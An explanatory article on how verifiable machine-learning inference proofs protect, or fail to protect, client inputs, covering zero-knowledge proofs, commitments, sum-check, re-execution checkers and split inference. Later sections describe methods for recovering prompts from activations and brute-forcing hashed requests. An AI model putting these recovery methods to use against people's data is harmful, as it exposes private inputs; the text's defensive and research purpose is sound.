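# Privacy of client inputs in verifiable machine-learning inference

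## What does a proof of a model's answer show, and whose secrets does it hide?

Verifiable machine-learning inference uses cryptography to check the computation of a machine-learning model that runs on someone else's computers. Inference means running a trained model on a new input, such as a chat prompt or a lung scan, to get an answer. Many models need more hardware than their users own, so a company runs the model and customers send it their data. Ordinarily the customer gets back only an answer. A verifiable service also returns a proof, which the customer can check with much less work than running the model would take.

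The client is the customer, a person or an organization, and the provider is the company that runs the model. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or inspect these open-weight models. Others keep the weights secret and sell only the answers.

### What the client and the provider want

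The client wants a correct answer, meaning one that the advertised model computed from the data the client sent. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider may use behind a model's public interface without the client noticing: a smaller model at busy times, a version with coarsely rounded weights, a shortened copy of the client's text, or a stored reply to an earlier, similar request. Each of these saves the provider money, and if this happens only occasionally, the text of the reply won't reveal it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that clients sometimes buy through an aggregator that routes requests among several providers, so they may not know whose machines answered.

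The client may also want to keep its data private, so that the provider learns nothing beyond stated facts such as the data's length. *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* (Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which the client is a healthcare provider that sends lung images to an outside company to screen them for infection. A patient could be hurt by a wrong prediction or by the company's misuse of the images, and a guarantee against one does not protect against the other.

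The provider often wants to keep the model private. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that service providers treat trained models as valuable intellectual property and are reluctant to reveal the weights or the internal steps of a computation. This concern doesn't apply to open-weight models.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Homomorphic encryption protects the input by letting a server compute on data it cannot read, but Riasi and colleagues point out that the server could use poor weights and the client could not tell. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a verification-only mode, in which the client learns that the response came from the claimed model but the server still reads the prompt, as in today's services.

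### Catching a false answer modulo 101

A proof in ordinary mathematics is a text that a reader checks line by line. Cryptographers use the word more loosely. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines a proof as an exchange of messages between a prover, who may have enormous computing power, and a verifier, who has little but can toss coins and keep the results secret. By accepting a very small risk of error, the verifier can check claims that it could never work out alone.

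A proof system needs two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that a false claim passes the check only with tiny probability, whatever the prover tries. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022) illustrates both with a business that pays a cloud company to run a program on its data. The business sends the cloud a series of unpredictable questions about the result, and a cloud that returned a wrong output will almost certainly answer at least one of them incorrectly. In many practical systems, soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Specialists call such a system an "argument", but most writing on machine learning uses "proof" for both kinds.

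Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the oldest checks of this kind in 1977. It is well suited to machine learning because much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Suppose a model consists of a single table, the matrix M = [[2,1],[0,3]], and all arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning we keep only the remainder after division by 101. The client sends the input x = (5,7). An honest server computes 2·5 + 1·7 = 17 and 0·5 + 3·7 = 21, and returns y = (17,21).

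To check this without repeating the multiplication, the client picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1,10), and works out two values.

- From the answer, r·y = 1·17 + 10·21 = 227, which leaves 25.
- From the model and the input, r·M = (1·2 + 10·0, 1·1 + 10·3) = (2,31), and then (r·M)·x = 2·5 + 31·7 = 227, which again leaves 25.

The two values agree because both are the product r times M times x, with the brackets in different places. Suppose the server cheats and returns (17,22). The client computes 17 + 220 = 237, which leaves a remainder of 35. Since 35 is not 25, the client rejects the answer.

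The false answer (17,22) is off by (0,1), so the check misses it only if the second number in r is 0. For any given wrong answer, 101 of the 10,201 possible pairs r fail to expose it, or one in 101. That error rate is far too high for real use. Goldwasser and colleagues give the standard solution, which is to repeat the check with fresh randomness. Five independent rounds reduce the risk to about one in ten billion. A larger modulus also works. Merbaum and colleagues compute with 31-bit numbers, where a single round with a random r would miss at most about one false answer in a billion.

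The server must not learn r before it answers. If it knew r = (1,10), it could return (7,22), for which r·y is 7 + 220 = 227, the same total as before. The client would then accept an answer that is wrong in both entries.

Freivalds designed his check for the product of two large matrices, where checking takes much less work than multiplying. With a single input, as Merbaum and colleagues observe, computing r·M takes as much work as computing the answer, so the client gains only if somebody computes r·M in advance or the client reuses it. But if the client reuses r·M, the server can learn a little about r from each accepted or rejected answer. Merbaum and colleagues' system encodes the public matrix once, and the client then needs only a few rows of the encoded copy for each check.

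The client caught the server cheating, but the server still saw the input x = (5,7), because it had to multiply x by M. The check does not require the client to hide x or help it do so. (The client could disguise x with a random mask before sending it, but would then need an efficient way to remove the mask's effect from the answer.) The check did not protect the provider's privacy either, because the client used M itself to compute r·M. That works for an open-weight model but not for a secret one. Giving the client r·M instead would soon reveal M, since a client that chose r = (1,0) would learn its entire first row.

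### Statement, witness and zero knowledge

When the model is secret, the provider needs a way to convince the client that a computation was done correctly, even though the client cannot see all of it. The proof involves a statement, which is the public claim, and a witness, which is the secret values the prover uses to show that the claim is true.

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with the example of a benefit that depends on income. The eligibility threshold, $30,000, is public. The applicant's income is the witness, and the applicant proves that it satisfies the rule without disclosing it.

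A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else to the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues made this precise: the verifier learns nothing more if it could have produced everything it saw during the exchange by itself, knowing only that the statement is true. Schnorr's protocol, which Thaler explains at length, is simple enough to follow with small numbers.

Alice has a secret number, 7. She publishes 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23, and wants to prove to Bob that she knows the exponent. Bob could find an exponent this small by trial and error, but in practice the numbers are so large that nobody can.

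1. Alice picks a random exponent, 4, and sends Bob 2 to the power 4, which is 16.
2. Bob replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. Alice sends back 3·7 + 4 = 25, which she reduces to 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
4. Bob checks that 2 to the power 3, which is 8, equals 16 times 13 to the power 3. That product also leaves 8, so he accepts.

Someone who did not know the secret could prepare for one challenge at most, and in this example would succeed one time in 11. But Bob can also write a record of such a conversation without Alice. He first chooses the challenge 3 and the final reply 5, then calculates the opening number that makes the check succeed, 18, which gives the record (18, 3, 5). As long as Bob draws his challenges at random, records made this way look exactly like real ones, so he cannot have learned anything about the number 7 from a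 real one. The forgery doesn't damage soundness, because in a live exchange Alice has to send her opening number before she hears the challenge.

As a result, a third person has no reason to believe Bob's record of the exchange. Thaler calls such proofs non-transferable. Many practical systems get around this by having the prover compute the challenge from a hash of its own earlier message, whose output it cannot control. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check and pass on.

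In both examples, the secret belongs to the party making the proof. Alice proves something about her own number, and the applicant about their own income. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) accordingly describe the strongest forms of zero knowledge as a kind of privacy for the prover.

### Why the client's data falls outside the protection

Peng and colleagues, whose survey covers work published up to August 2025, describe the standard arrangement for a machine-learning service. The provider produces the proof, the client verifies it, the input and the answer are public, and the weights are the witness. A zero-knowledge proof then hides the weights from the client, but it does not protect data that the provider already holds.

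The definition of zero knowledge by Goldwasser and colleagues limits what any verifier, honest or not, can learn from the prover. It does not limit what the prover knows, and the prover must know something to have anything to prove. If the client's data arrives unencrypted, the provider, acting as prover, has it before beginning the proof, and no cleverer proof can change that.

Several papers on verifiable inference acknowledge that the provider sees the client's input. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) hides the weights and the internal values of the computation from verifiers and auditors, but the provider reads the prompt in cleartext, as in any ordinary cloud service. Song assumes a provider that may cheat in every possible way and already holds all the user data. Riasi and colleagues, whose own system encrypts the input, consider the provider's access to it the main limitation of earlier verifiable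 schemes. They add that zero knowledge does not fully protect even the provider, because a client can sometimes reconstruct a model from enough of its answers.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, defines proofs of inference as working "without revealing the model weights or the inputs themselves". That can be true for an outside auditor who receives only the proof, but the platform that ran the model still sees the inputs. A hospital that chose a supplier based on this definition would not get the privacy it expected. Few buyers face this choice for now, since none of the four vendors in the taxonomy sells such proofs as a product.

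A client could in principle run an open-weight model on its own machine and make the proof itself. Zero knowledge would then hide its data from everyone it showed the proof to, as it does for the benefit applicant. But clients use a provider mostly because they cannot run the model, and making a proof usually takes far more computation than running the model.

### What a commitment to a private model shows

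If the weights are secret, the claim "this answer came from our model" has no fixed meaning unless the client has something that stands in for them. The provider therefore publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights, usually with random numbers mixed in. According to Thaler, a good commitment is binding, meaning the provider cannot later pass off different weights as the ones behind it, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights. No scheme can offer both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so at least one of them depends on a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

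*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) gives the statement to be proved for a private language model. It contains the model's architecture (the arrangement and size of its layers), the prompt, the answer and a commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts if there are weights that match the commitment and produce this answer from this prompt. The proof hides the weights.

That gives the client consistency. If Monday's and Friday's answers both pass against the same commitment, the same weights produced both, so the provider did not switch to a cheaper model in between. The client also needs to know that everyone sees the same commitment. Otherwise, a provider could give each client a different commitment and serve each a different model with valid proofs. This is a good reason to insist that the provider publish the commitment.

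A proof does not show that the committed model is a good one. Suppose the provider in the earlier example commits to a bad copy of the model in which the 3 has become a 4. For the input (5,7), the bad model gives (17,28), and the proof passes because that is the correct output of the committed weights. A client that has never seen the real weights cannot detect the error. Riasi and colleagues assume that the provider starts with a well-trained model. The commitment also does not show that the model is as large as advertised. Gong and colleagues found that a provider can declare a large architecture but do only the work of a much smaller one, and every proof still passes. The problem mostly goes away with open-weight models, because the client can check that the commitment matches the published file.

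Peng and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which they call verifiable testing. The provider proves that the committed model reached a stated score on a stated test set. If the provider also proves each answer, the client can verify that the model answering is the one that earned the score. However, the model may perform differently on the client's kind of data, and if the test questions were public before the provider committed to the model, the provider could have trained on them.

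The exact wording of the statement being proved matters as much as the commitment. Song's system, for instance, checks a random sample of the steps behind a response and guarantees only that the share of bad computation stays below a public threshold. At the default threshold of one half, a provider could skip just under half of the committed work in any one category, on every response, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheats are cruder, since sending a request to a cheaper model spoils nearly all of the computation. Stricter settings are also available, though a threshold of one tenth makes proving costs about 6.6 times higher. This seems a reasonable trade-off for catching a provider that is trying to save money, but a client who hears only that the answer comes "with a proof" would probably assume a stronger guarantee.

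### Who might see the input

A client deciding whether to send its data should think about more people than the provider's management.

- The provider's systems read the input on arrival in an ordinary verifiable service, because they compute on it directly.
- The provider's staff can read whatever the machines and logs they work with contain. A proof that the computation was correct puts no restriction on them.
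- An intruder who breaks into the provider's systems gets whatever is stored there. Peng and colleagues name frequent data breaches as one of the reasons clients hesitate to hand over sensitive data at all.
- Outside verifiers, such as an auditor or a regulator, may need the input in order to check the proof. In the standard arrangement it is part of the public statement. Wang's design can make it part of the witness instead, in which case an auditor sees only a commitment to it.
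- Readers of a published proof are in the same position as outside verifiers, except that nobody chose them. Song expects clients to forward proofs and therefore requires that the provider's secrets stay hidden from anyone who holds one. But checking one of Song's proofs takes the request as well as the response, so a client who wants strangers to verify what a chatbot told it has to show them what it asked.

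## Why do most verifiable services receive the client's data unencrypted?

The provider has to prove that it did the model's arithmetic correctly. It needs the client's data both to do that arithmetic and to make the proof.

### From an answer to a proof

The small model from the previous section has weights M = [[2,1],[0,3]]. The client sends x = (5,7), and multiplying M by x gives (17,21), with all arithmetic modulo 101. A neural network then applies a simple rule, called an activation function, to each number. If the rule is to subtract 20 and replace anything negative with zero, (17,21) becomes (−3,1), and the final answer is (0,1).

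One job the provider can do before it has any clients is to convert the model's weights to whole numbers, because proofs use whole numbers while models normally calculate with rounded decimals. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a near match between the two calculations isn't enough. Decimal results change slightly with the software and with the other requests running at the same time, and one different word in a reply changes every word after it. Solberg therefore defines an exact whole-number version of the model, which the provider has to serve. This version is somewhat less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model, the whole-number version's first choice of next word matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Song objects that commercial services don't run such versions, and instead allows a small rounding error in each step of the ordinary model.

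Modulo 101, the whole numbers 227 and 25 are the same, so a provider could substitute one for the other if a check compared only remainders. Solberg works modulo a prime of about two billion, and the proof has to show that no total gets large enough to wrap around.

The provider's other early job is to commit to the weights. So far it has not needed the client's data.

When a request arrives, the provider runs the whole-number model on it and records the intermediate values, which are 17, 21, −3 and 1 in the example. For a real model and a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), Solberg counts about 600 billion recorded values. These don't fit in the machine's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes some values instead of storing them. Song's design records values while the model answers and makes the proof in the background afterwards. A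 provider that works this way has to keep data derived from the prompt for longer than an ordinary service would.

The proof relies mostly on two tools. For multiplications, provers use the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. To prove that 2·5 + 1·7 = 17, for example, the provider writes the weights as a line, W(t) = 2 − t, which equals 2 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. It similarly writes the inputs, 5 and 7, as x(t) = 5 + 2t. The product of the two lines is q(t) = 10 − t − 2t².

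1. The provider sends the client q.
2. The client checks that q(0) + q(1) is 10 + 7 = 17, as claimed.
3. The client picks a random value of t, say 3, and computes q(3) = −11.
4. The client checks that W(3) times x(3) gives the same result. It does, since W(3) = −1 and x(3) = 11.

The client gets W(3) from the provider, with evidence that it matches the commitment to the weights, and computes x(3) from its own input. A provider that claimed 18 would have to send a false q. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so the client's random choice would miss the lie with probability at most 2/101. Solberg draws the random values from a set of about 2^124. For longer lists the protocol adds rounds, each of which halves the problem, so a list of 1,024 entries takes ten rounds. The client's messages stay short, but the provider has to go through the whole list to compute its messages.

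A network has many layers, and the provider doesn't send the client the values passed between them. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, a protocol called GKR after its inventors' initials. It starts at the answer and works backward to the input. Checking each layer leaves the client with a claim about a random mixture of the values in the layer before it, which the next sum-check tests. The client can check the last claim itself because it knows the input it sent.

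Sum-check does not handle the activation function well, since "replace negatives with zero" is not a sum of products. Modulo 101, −3 is the same as 98, so the number doesn't even have a sign. Provers get around this with a public table of permitted pairs, such as (−3,0) and (1,1), and show that every recorded pair appears in it. One popular method compares two sums of fractions at a random number Z:

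Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

On the left, each aᵢ is a pair that the provider recorded, combined into a single number. On the right, each v is a table entry, and m(v) is how many times the model used it. A recorded pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left with no match on the right, so the sums almost certainly differ. The method fails if there are too many lookups, because a false entry used exactly as many times as the modulus would count as zero. Solberg's 16,384-token text needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times the modulus, so the prover has to split them into smaller groups.

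The provider therefore needs readable data, or values calculated from it, at every stage after the commitment, when it runs the model, records the values, forms q, and counts the lookups. Hiding the input from the provider requires changing both how the model runs and how the proof works.

### Proving systems since 2017

The division of roles has hardly changed since the first systems. SafetyNets (2017) used sum-check to let a client verify small neural networks on an untrusted server. It hid nothing and could handle only activation functions that are multiplications, such as squaring. VeriML mainly let a client check that a provider had trained a model as agreed. zkCNN (2021) hid the weights of image classifiers from the client. It reported 88 seconds of proving and a 341 KB proof for VGG16, a network with about 15 million weights. ezDPS (2023) hid the parameters of an older kind of classifier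 along with the data processing before it.

zkLLM (2024) brought the method to language models. Solberg credits it with proving models of up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes, and its proofs were smaller than 200 KB. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, are less generous and describe it as covering only certain components of the computation, such as the step that turns scores into probabilities. In all five systems the provider received the data in readable form.

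Published proving times can mislead. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an answer from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds while keeping the weights hidden from the client. Gailly and colleagues call this a partial implementation for a single output token. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT on 64 tokens using a machine with 192 processor cores, it took 147.7 seconds. The model itself took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine, so proving took about 1,600 times as long as producing the answer.

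Four systems from 2026 attack this cost in different ways.

- DeepProve covers every token of a reply. Instead of proving each step of writing the text, the prover certifies the finished sequence. Gailly and colleagues report about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.
- zkComposer cuts the proof into pieces, for example one per group of layers, so that many processor cores can work at once. Sanjaya and colleagues had noticed that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads. Neighboring pieces share a commitment to the values that pass between them, which stops the provider from changing those values at the seam. The split made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. The weights stay hidden from the client, as do the values at the seams, which the prover covers with random numbers.
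- OpenLLM, by Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, breaks a model into standard operations, each with its own efficient proof, so that designers don't have to start again for every new architecture.
- FlashProve comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and academic cryptographers. It is the first of these to prove a model of roughly commercial size.

Anthropic announced FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Solberg, whose own system competes with it, describes it in detail. The model is a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 400.7 billion weights, and each token uses about 16 billion of them. The prover handles 24 requests at a time, each up to 1,024 tokens long, at about 111 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 data-center chip, or about nine seconds of chip time per request. If the whole batch finishes together, though, a client would have to wait nearly four minutes.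 The proof hides the weights from the client and is about 18.8 MB per request.

These figures are impressive, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg also points out that FlashProve would accept a reply the provider had cut short as simply a shorter reply. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient commercial setup needs just to read the prompt.

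Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops, but it hides nothing from the client. Solberg recommends it only for open-weight models. On one graphics card, a request of 4,096 tokens to a 32-billion-weight model takes 92.5 seconds to prove and costs about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers.

FlashProve-Next, Song's system, hides the weights, the provider's instructions and the model's reasoning. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, at a setting that allows roughly a one-in-a-million chance of error. Song has not yet proved that the fast version used in this test is zero-knowledge.

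| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | What the client has to check | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, a small model | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds of work (range includes GPT-2) | Gailly and colleagues |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | a proof of 18.8 MB | Solberg |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | a proof of about 135 MB, 19 seconds of work | Solberg |
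| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per reply | a proof of about 8 MB | Song |

The rows are not a ranking, because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Proving only a random selection of layers also saves time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this with a modified copy of DeepProve and scales to Llama-2-70B, though its result for that model comes from a single run. Song observes that the prototype loses the zero-knowledge property in the process.

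### Why designers leave the input readable

Most of this work, including that of Qu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, assumes a client who fears that the provider will substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the user. Sanjaya and colleagues consider models that have been tested for fairness or quality, because the test result is of no use to the client if the provider then runs another model.

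Hiding the prompt from the provider does nothing against these threats. Clients of ordinary AI services already send readable prompts, so a verifiable service that reads them is no less private, and it also lets clients verify the inference. Merbaum and colleagues evidently see a demand for verification without privacy, since Maverick, which can hide the input, also has a mode that only verifies.

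A readable input also makes the proof simpler. In the sum-check example, the client worked out x(3) itself, so the provider didn't have to commit to the input or prove anything about it. A readable input also lets the provider keep the techniques that make AI services affordable, which Song insists the proof must not disturb. One is prefix caching, in which the provider stores the work done on a piece of text, such as a long set of instructions, and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. The provider can't do that if each copy of the text is randomly disguised in a different way.

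Producing a proof already takes tens of times as long as computing the answer, so designers have understandably put off the problem of keeping the client's data private, which is also computationally demanding. I think this is reasonable for clients who would use the service anyway, but it doesn't help a hospital that is not allowed to show its scans to the provider.

### Hidden from whom?

Descriptions of these proofs often suggest more privacy than the proofs provide. Polyhedra's blog post *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a proof that a model ran correctly "without revealing any sensitive information" and lists input data among the things that stay private. Peng and colleagues also name inference inputs among the data that these proofs need not disclose, but in their diagram of the process, the client sends its input to the provider, which runs the model on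 it.

As with the definition in *Beyond Training*, the promise can hold for an outside auditor but not for the provider that makes the proof. It holds for the auditor only if the provider moves the question into the witness and publishes a hiding commitment to it, as Wang's design allows. The auditor then can't calculate x(3), so the provider also supplies that value in disguised form, with evidence that it matches the commitment.

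The client has to take part in this arrangement. Otherwise a provider could commit to a different prompt, answer that one correctly, and produce a valid proof. If the provider gives the client the random numbers used in the commitment, the client can rule this out by recomputing the commitment from its own prompt.

### When the owner of the data makes the proof

The client can also run the model and prove the result, as the benefit applicant did in the previous section. If a lender publishes a model that scores loan applicants, an applicant could run it at home on their own bank records and send the lender the score with a proof that doesn't reveal the records.

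The proof has to be zero-knowledge, which the plain sum-check protocol is not. In the example, a lender who knows that the first weight is 2 and sees that q(0) = 10 can work out that the first entry of the data is 5. The standard remedy is for the prover to commit to a random curve beforehand and mix it into q, so that the lender sees only the mixture. The lender can still check the total, because the prover also reveals what the random curve adds to it. Solberg lists this masking among the pieces Sable still lacks, so Sable would not suit the applicant, even though it works well with public models.

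GPT-2 is a useful example of the resources needed, since its weights are public and anyone can run it. In Sanjaya and colleagues' tests, proving 64 tokens (about a short paragraph) with zkGPT took two and a half minutes on 192 cores and used 240.5 GB of memory. Proving 256 tokens used 532.4 GB. zkGPT hides the weights and leaves the text public. A data owner would need to hide the text and leave the weights public instead, but the model's arithmetic would be the same, so the time and memory should be of the same order.

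Few people have such a machine at home. zkComposer lets an owner make the pieces of the proof one after another and hold only one in memory at a time. Sanjaya and colleagues cut peak memory by up to 8.1 times this way. If the full saving applied to the 64-token case, about 30 GB would be enough, which a good desktop computer has. But this would be slower than making the pieces in parallel. GPT-2 is also far weaker than the models people now pay to use.

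If the applicant rents a bigger machine, the company that owns it could read the applicant's data, because the prover needs the data in readable form. The applicant would then have no more privacy than an ordinary client.

An applicant could invent the records, because the proof shows only that some set of records produces this score under the published model. The lender would therefore want the bank to sign the records and the proof to show that the hidden records carry a valid signature, which adds to the applicant's computation. Zero knowledge also doesn't hide the score, and a detailed enough output can reveal part of the data used to compute it.

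## What can the proof, the people who check it or the traffic reveal?

A client may be willing to let the provider, but nobody else, read its data. Other parties still handle something derived from that data. An auditor checks the proof, another company may rerun the model, and a network operator carries the messages. They can still learn some things about the input even when encryption keeps the provider from reading it.

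### Proofs without zero knowledge

Suppose the layer from before, with weights M = [[2,1],[0,3]], is in the middle of an open-weight network. Its input (5,7) and output (17,21) are intermediate values that an auditor never sees. The auditor knows M and checks the layer with sum-check, which needs one extra step because the layer has two outputs.

1. The auditor picks a random number, 3, and the provider sends the matching mixture of the outputs, (1−3)·17 + 3·21 = 29.
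2. The auditor mixes the rows of M the same way and gets (−4,7). The claim is now that −4 times the first input plus 7 times the second is 29.
3. The provider sends q(t) = −20 + 47t + 22t². The auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = −20 + 49 = 29.
4. The auditor picks t = 2, and the provider supplies the input's value there, 5 + 2·2 = 9. The check passes, because the weights give −4 + 11·2 = 18, and 18·9 = 162 = q(2).

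The proof is sound, but the auditor can recover the whole input by dividing by the known weights, as the lender could in the previous section. Dividing −20 by −4 gives 5, and dividing 49 by 7 gives 7.

A larger layer leaks more slowly. With 1,024 inputs there are ten rounds, and each gives the auditor about two new numbers. Each number is a random combination of the hidden values, and the auditor knows which combination because the weights are public. These twenty or so equations can't determine 1,024 unknowns, but about 52 proofs of the same input with fresh random numbers could. An auditor who already has a guess at the prompt needs only one proof to check it. They can run the open-weight model on the guessed text, compute the same combination and compare. If the random numbers come from a set as large as Solberg's, a wrong guess will almost never match.

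Sable's proofs are of this kind. For a single request the leak does little harm, because Sable's verifier has the prompt anyway. It matters when the provider proves several requests together to save time, because the verifier then needs all the prompts. Solberg therefore warns that a batch must come from one client or go to an auditor entitled to see everything in it. Each proof also reveals a few random parts of the committed weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all.

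The remedy is the random curve from the previous section, but each curve can be used only once. If two proofs use the same one, anyone who has both can subtract one from the other and cancel out the curve. Song therefore has the prover erase its masks after releasing a proof and forbids restoring them from a saved copy of the machine, which a routine backup system might otherwise do.

### Guessing the input from its hash

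Zero knowledge does not hide the public statement, which in Sable contains the full prompt and reply. To keep them out, a designer might publish a hash of the prompt instead, reasoning that nobody can invert a hash function.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs open-weight models on a network of independently owned computers and records the results on a blockchain. A scheduler uses a pseudorandom function of the request's hash to choose which computers answer the request and which check the answer. Anyone can confirm that the scheduler did not rig the choice, but they need the hash to do so.

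Suppose a clinic's software always asks for a summary of a person's insurance status in the same words, changing only the nine-digit identity number. An observer who knows the wording and has the request's hash can find the number without reversing the hash function, by hashing the request with every possible number and looking for a match. There are at most a billion versions, and a single graphics card can compute billions of common hashes a second. The observer can also tell from a plain hash when the same request comes in twice.

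Hashing the request together with a long random number, called a salt, prevents this by turning the plain hash into a hiding commitment. With a 256-bit salt, the observer would have to guess both the salt and the identity number, which is infeasible. The client can later prove what it asked by giving the salt to anyone it chooses. In VeriLLM, a salted hash would work just as well for choosing computers, provided that the client picks the salt. A scheduler that picked it could try different salts until the function selected the computers it wanted.

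The salts need as much protection as the data. Song points out that if they leak, anyone can test guesses about the data against a commitment offline.

### Checkers who rerun the model

Because proofs take so much computation, several systems have someone rerun the model instead. The checker has the finished text and can process it all at once, while the provider had to write it one token at a time. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the computation of the original run. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it, which suggests a much larger share.

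*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a provider's work by comparing activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. For every 32 tokens generated, the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. The checker recomputes these activations and allows small differences, because rounding differs from one machine to another and an exact comparison would reject honest providers. In the tests, this method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

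In one version of DiFR, the provider and the checker share the random seed that the model uses to choose its tokens. More than 98% of the checker's tokens then match the provider's, and the checker can detect within 300 tokens that a provider has secretly rounded its weights to 4 bits. The other version compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect the same rounding.

In all three systems the checker needs the readable prompt. VeriLLM sends its checkers the same kind of messages as the computer that answers, so that the messages don't reveal which job a machine has and checkers can't skip the work. With five checkers, six computers holding the first part of the model receive the client's text, and so does the scheduler. Their owners are strangers who joined the network by putting down a deposit, which they lose for wrong results. Wang and colleagues describe no penalty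 for reading the client's text.

A client using an open-weight model can check the provider's answers itself, without showing its inputs to anyone new. It need not check every answer, because a swapped model will show up across many replies. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. A hospital could send harmless test questions and rerun only those on a rented machine. This is cheap and exposes no patient data, but it shows only how the provider usually behaves and can't verify the answer on a particular scan. It also works only if the provider can't tell test questions from real ones.

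### Recovering a prompt from its activations

A system could try to protect the text by letting other parties see only activations. In split inference, the client runs the first few layers of the model on its own device and sends the resulting activations, instead of the text, to the provider, which runs the rest.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested how well this protects the prompt. The provider normally knows the client's layers, because it supplied them. The attack starts with random values in place of the prompt's tokens and runs them through those layers. It adjusts the values, over up to 2,000 rounds, until the result matches the activations the client sent, then replaces each value with the nearest real token.

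With the first five blocks of layers on the client's side, the attack recovered more than 98% of the tokens for most of the models. For the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, it recovered 99.3% of the tokens in a set of patients' messages to doctors. The attack takes at most minutes per prompt on a consumer graphics card. Two earlier attacks that Fan and Wang ran on the same model also recovered more than 98%, so the finding doesn't depend on one method.

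Two properties of language models help explain this. Fan and Wang cite a proof that different prompts almost always produce different activations, so the activations still contain the information needed to identify the prompt. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, show that tokens lie far apart in the numerical space that represents them, so a rough estimate is usually closest to the right token.

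Keeping more layers on the device helps only a little. In a test on the smallest Qwen3 model, where the client also set half of its activations to zero, the attack recovered 99% of the tokens of general questions when the client ran two blocks and 70% when it ran seven, which is still enough to read most questions. Adding random noise can hide the tokens, but it can also ruin the answers. Moderate noise left 87% of the tokens recoverable. Ten times as much noise reduced this to 3%, but when Fan and Wang asked why some people enjoy being scared, the model replied with a passage about whether an investment would be profitable.

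Noise aimed in a chosen direction works better than undirected noise. Fan and Wang's own defense calculates the change that confuses the attacker most and affects the answer least. In their example, the recovered prompt was gibberish and the model still answered the question sensibly. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) adds small trained modules to the client's layers and assumes that the attacker knows their weights. Both defenses are promising, but the evidence for them comes from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack may recover more, so split inference can't currently give a hospital a guarantee of privacy.

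These results also matter for systems that rerun models. VeriLLM splits the model across groups of computers, and the later groups receive activations instead of text. Fan and Wang's results suggest that the groups near the start could still read much of the prompt. TOPLOC's fingerprints come from the last layer, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies attacks on that layer's activations, though those attacks use the complete activations for every token.

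A fingerprint contains far less. TOPLOC sends a single 258-byte fingerprint for the whole prompt, while each token of a model like Llama takes about 17 bits to write down. A prompt of 4,000 tokens is about 8,500 bytes, so no attack could rebuild all of it from the fingerprint alone. An attacker can still use the fingerprint to confirm a guess, as with a plain hash, but has to run the model for each guess. For the clinic's fixed sentence, that would mean up to a billion runs on a short prompt, which is possible but would take a lot of computation.

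### When no proof arrives

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the hidden values, but the provider sometimes cannot make one. This can happen when a system proves a whole-number version of the model but the provider serves the ordinary version, because the two occasionally choose different words. Sable serves the whole-number version, so it fails more rarely. Its prover has to stop only when an intermediate value gets too large and the calculation becomes undefined. In both cases, whether a proof exists depends on the hidden values, so a missing proof reveals something about them.

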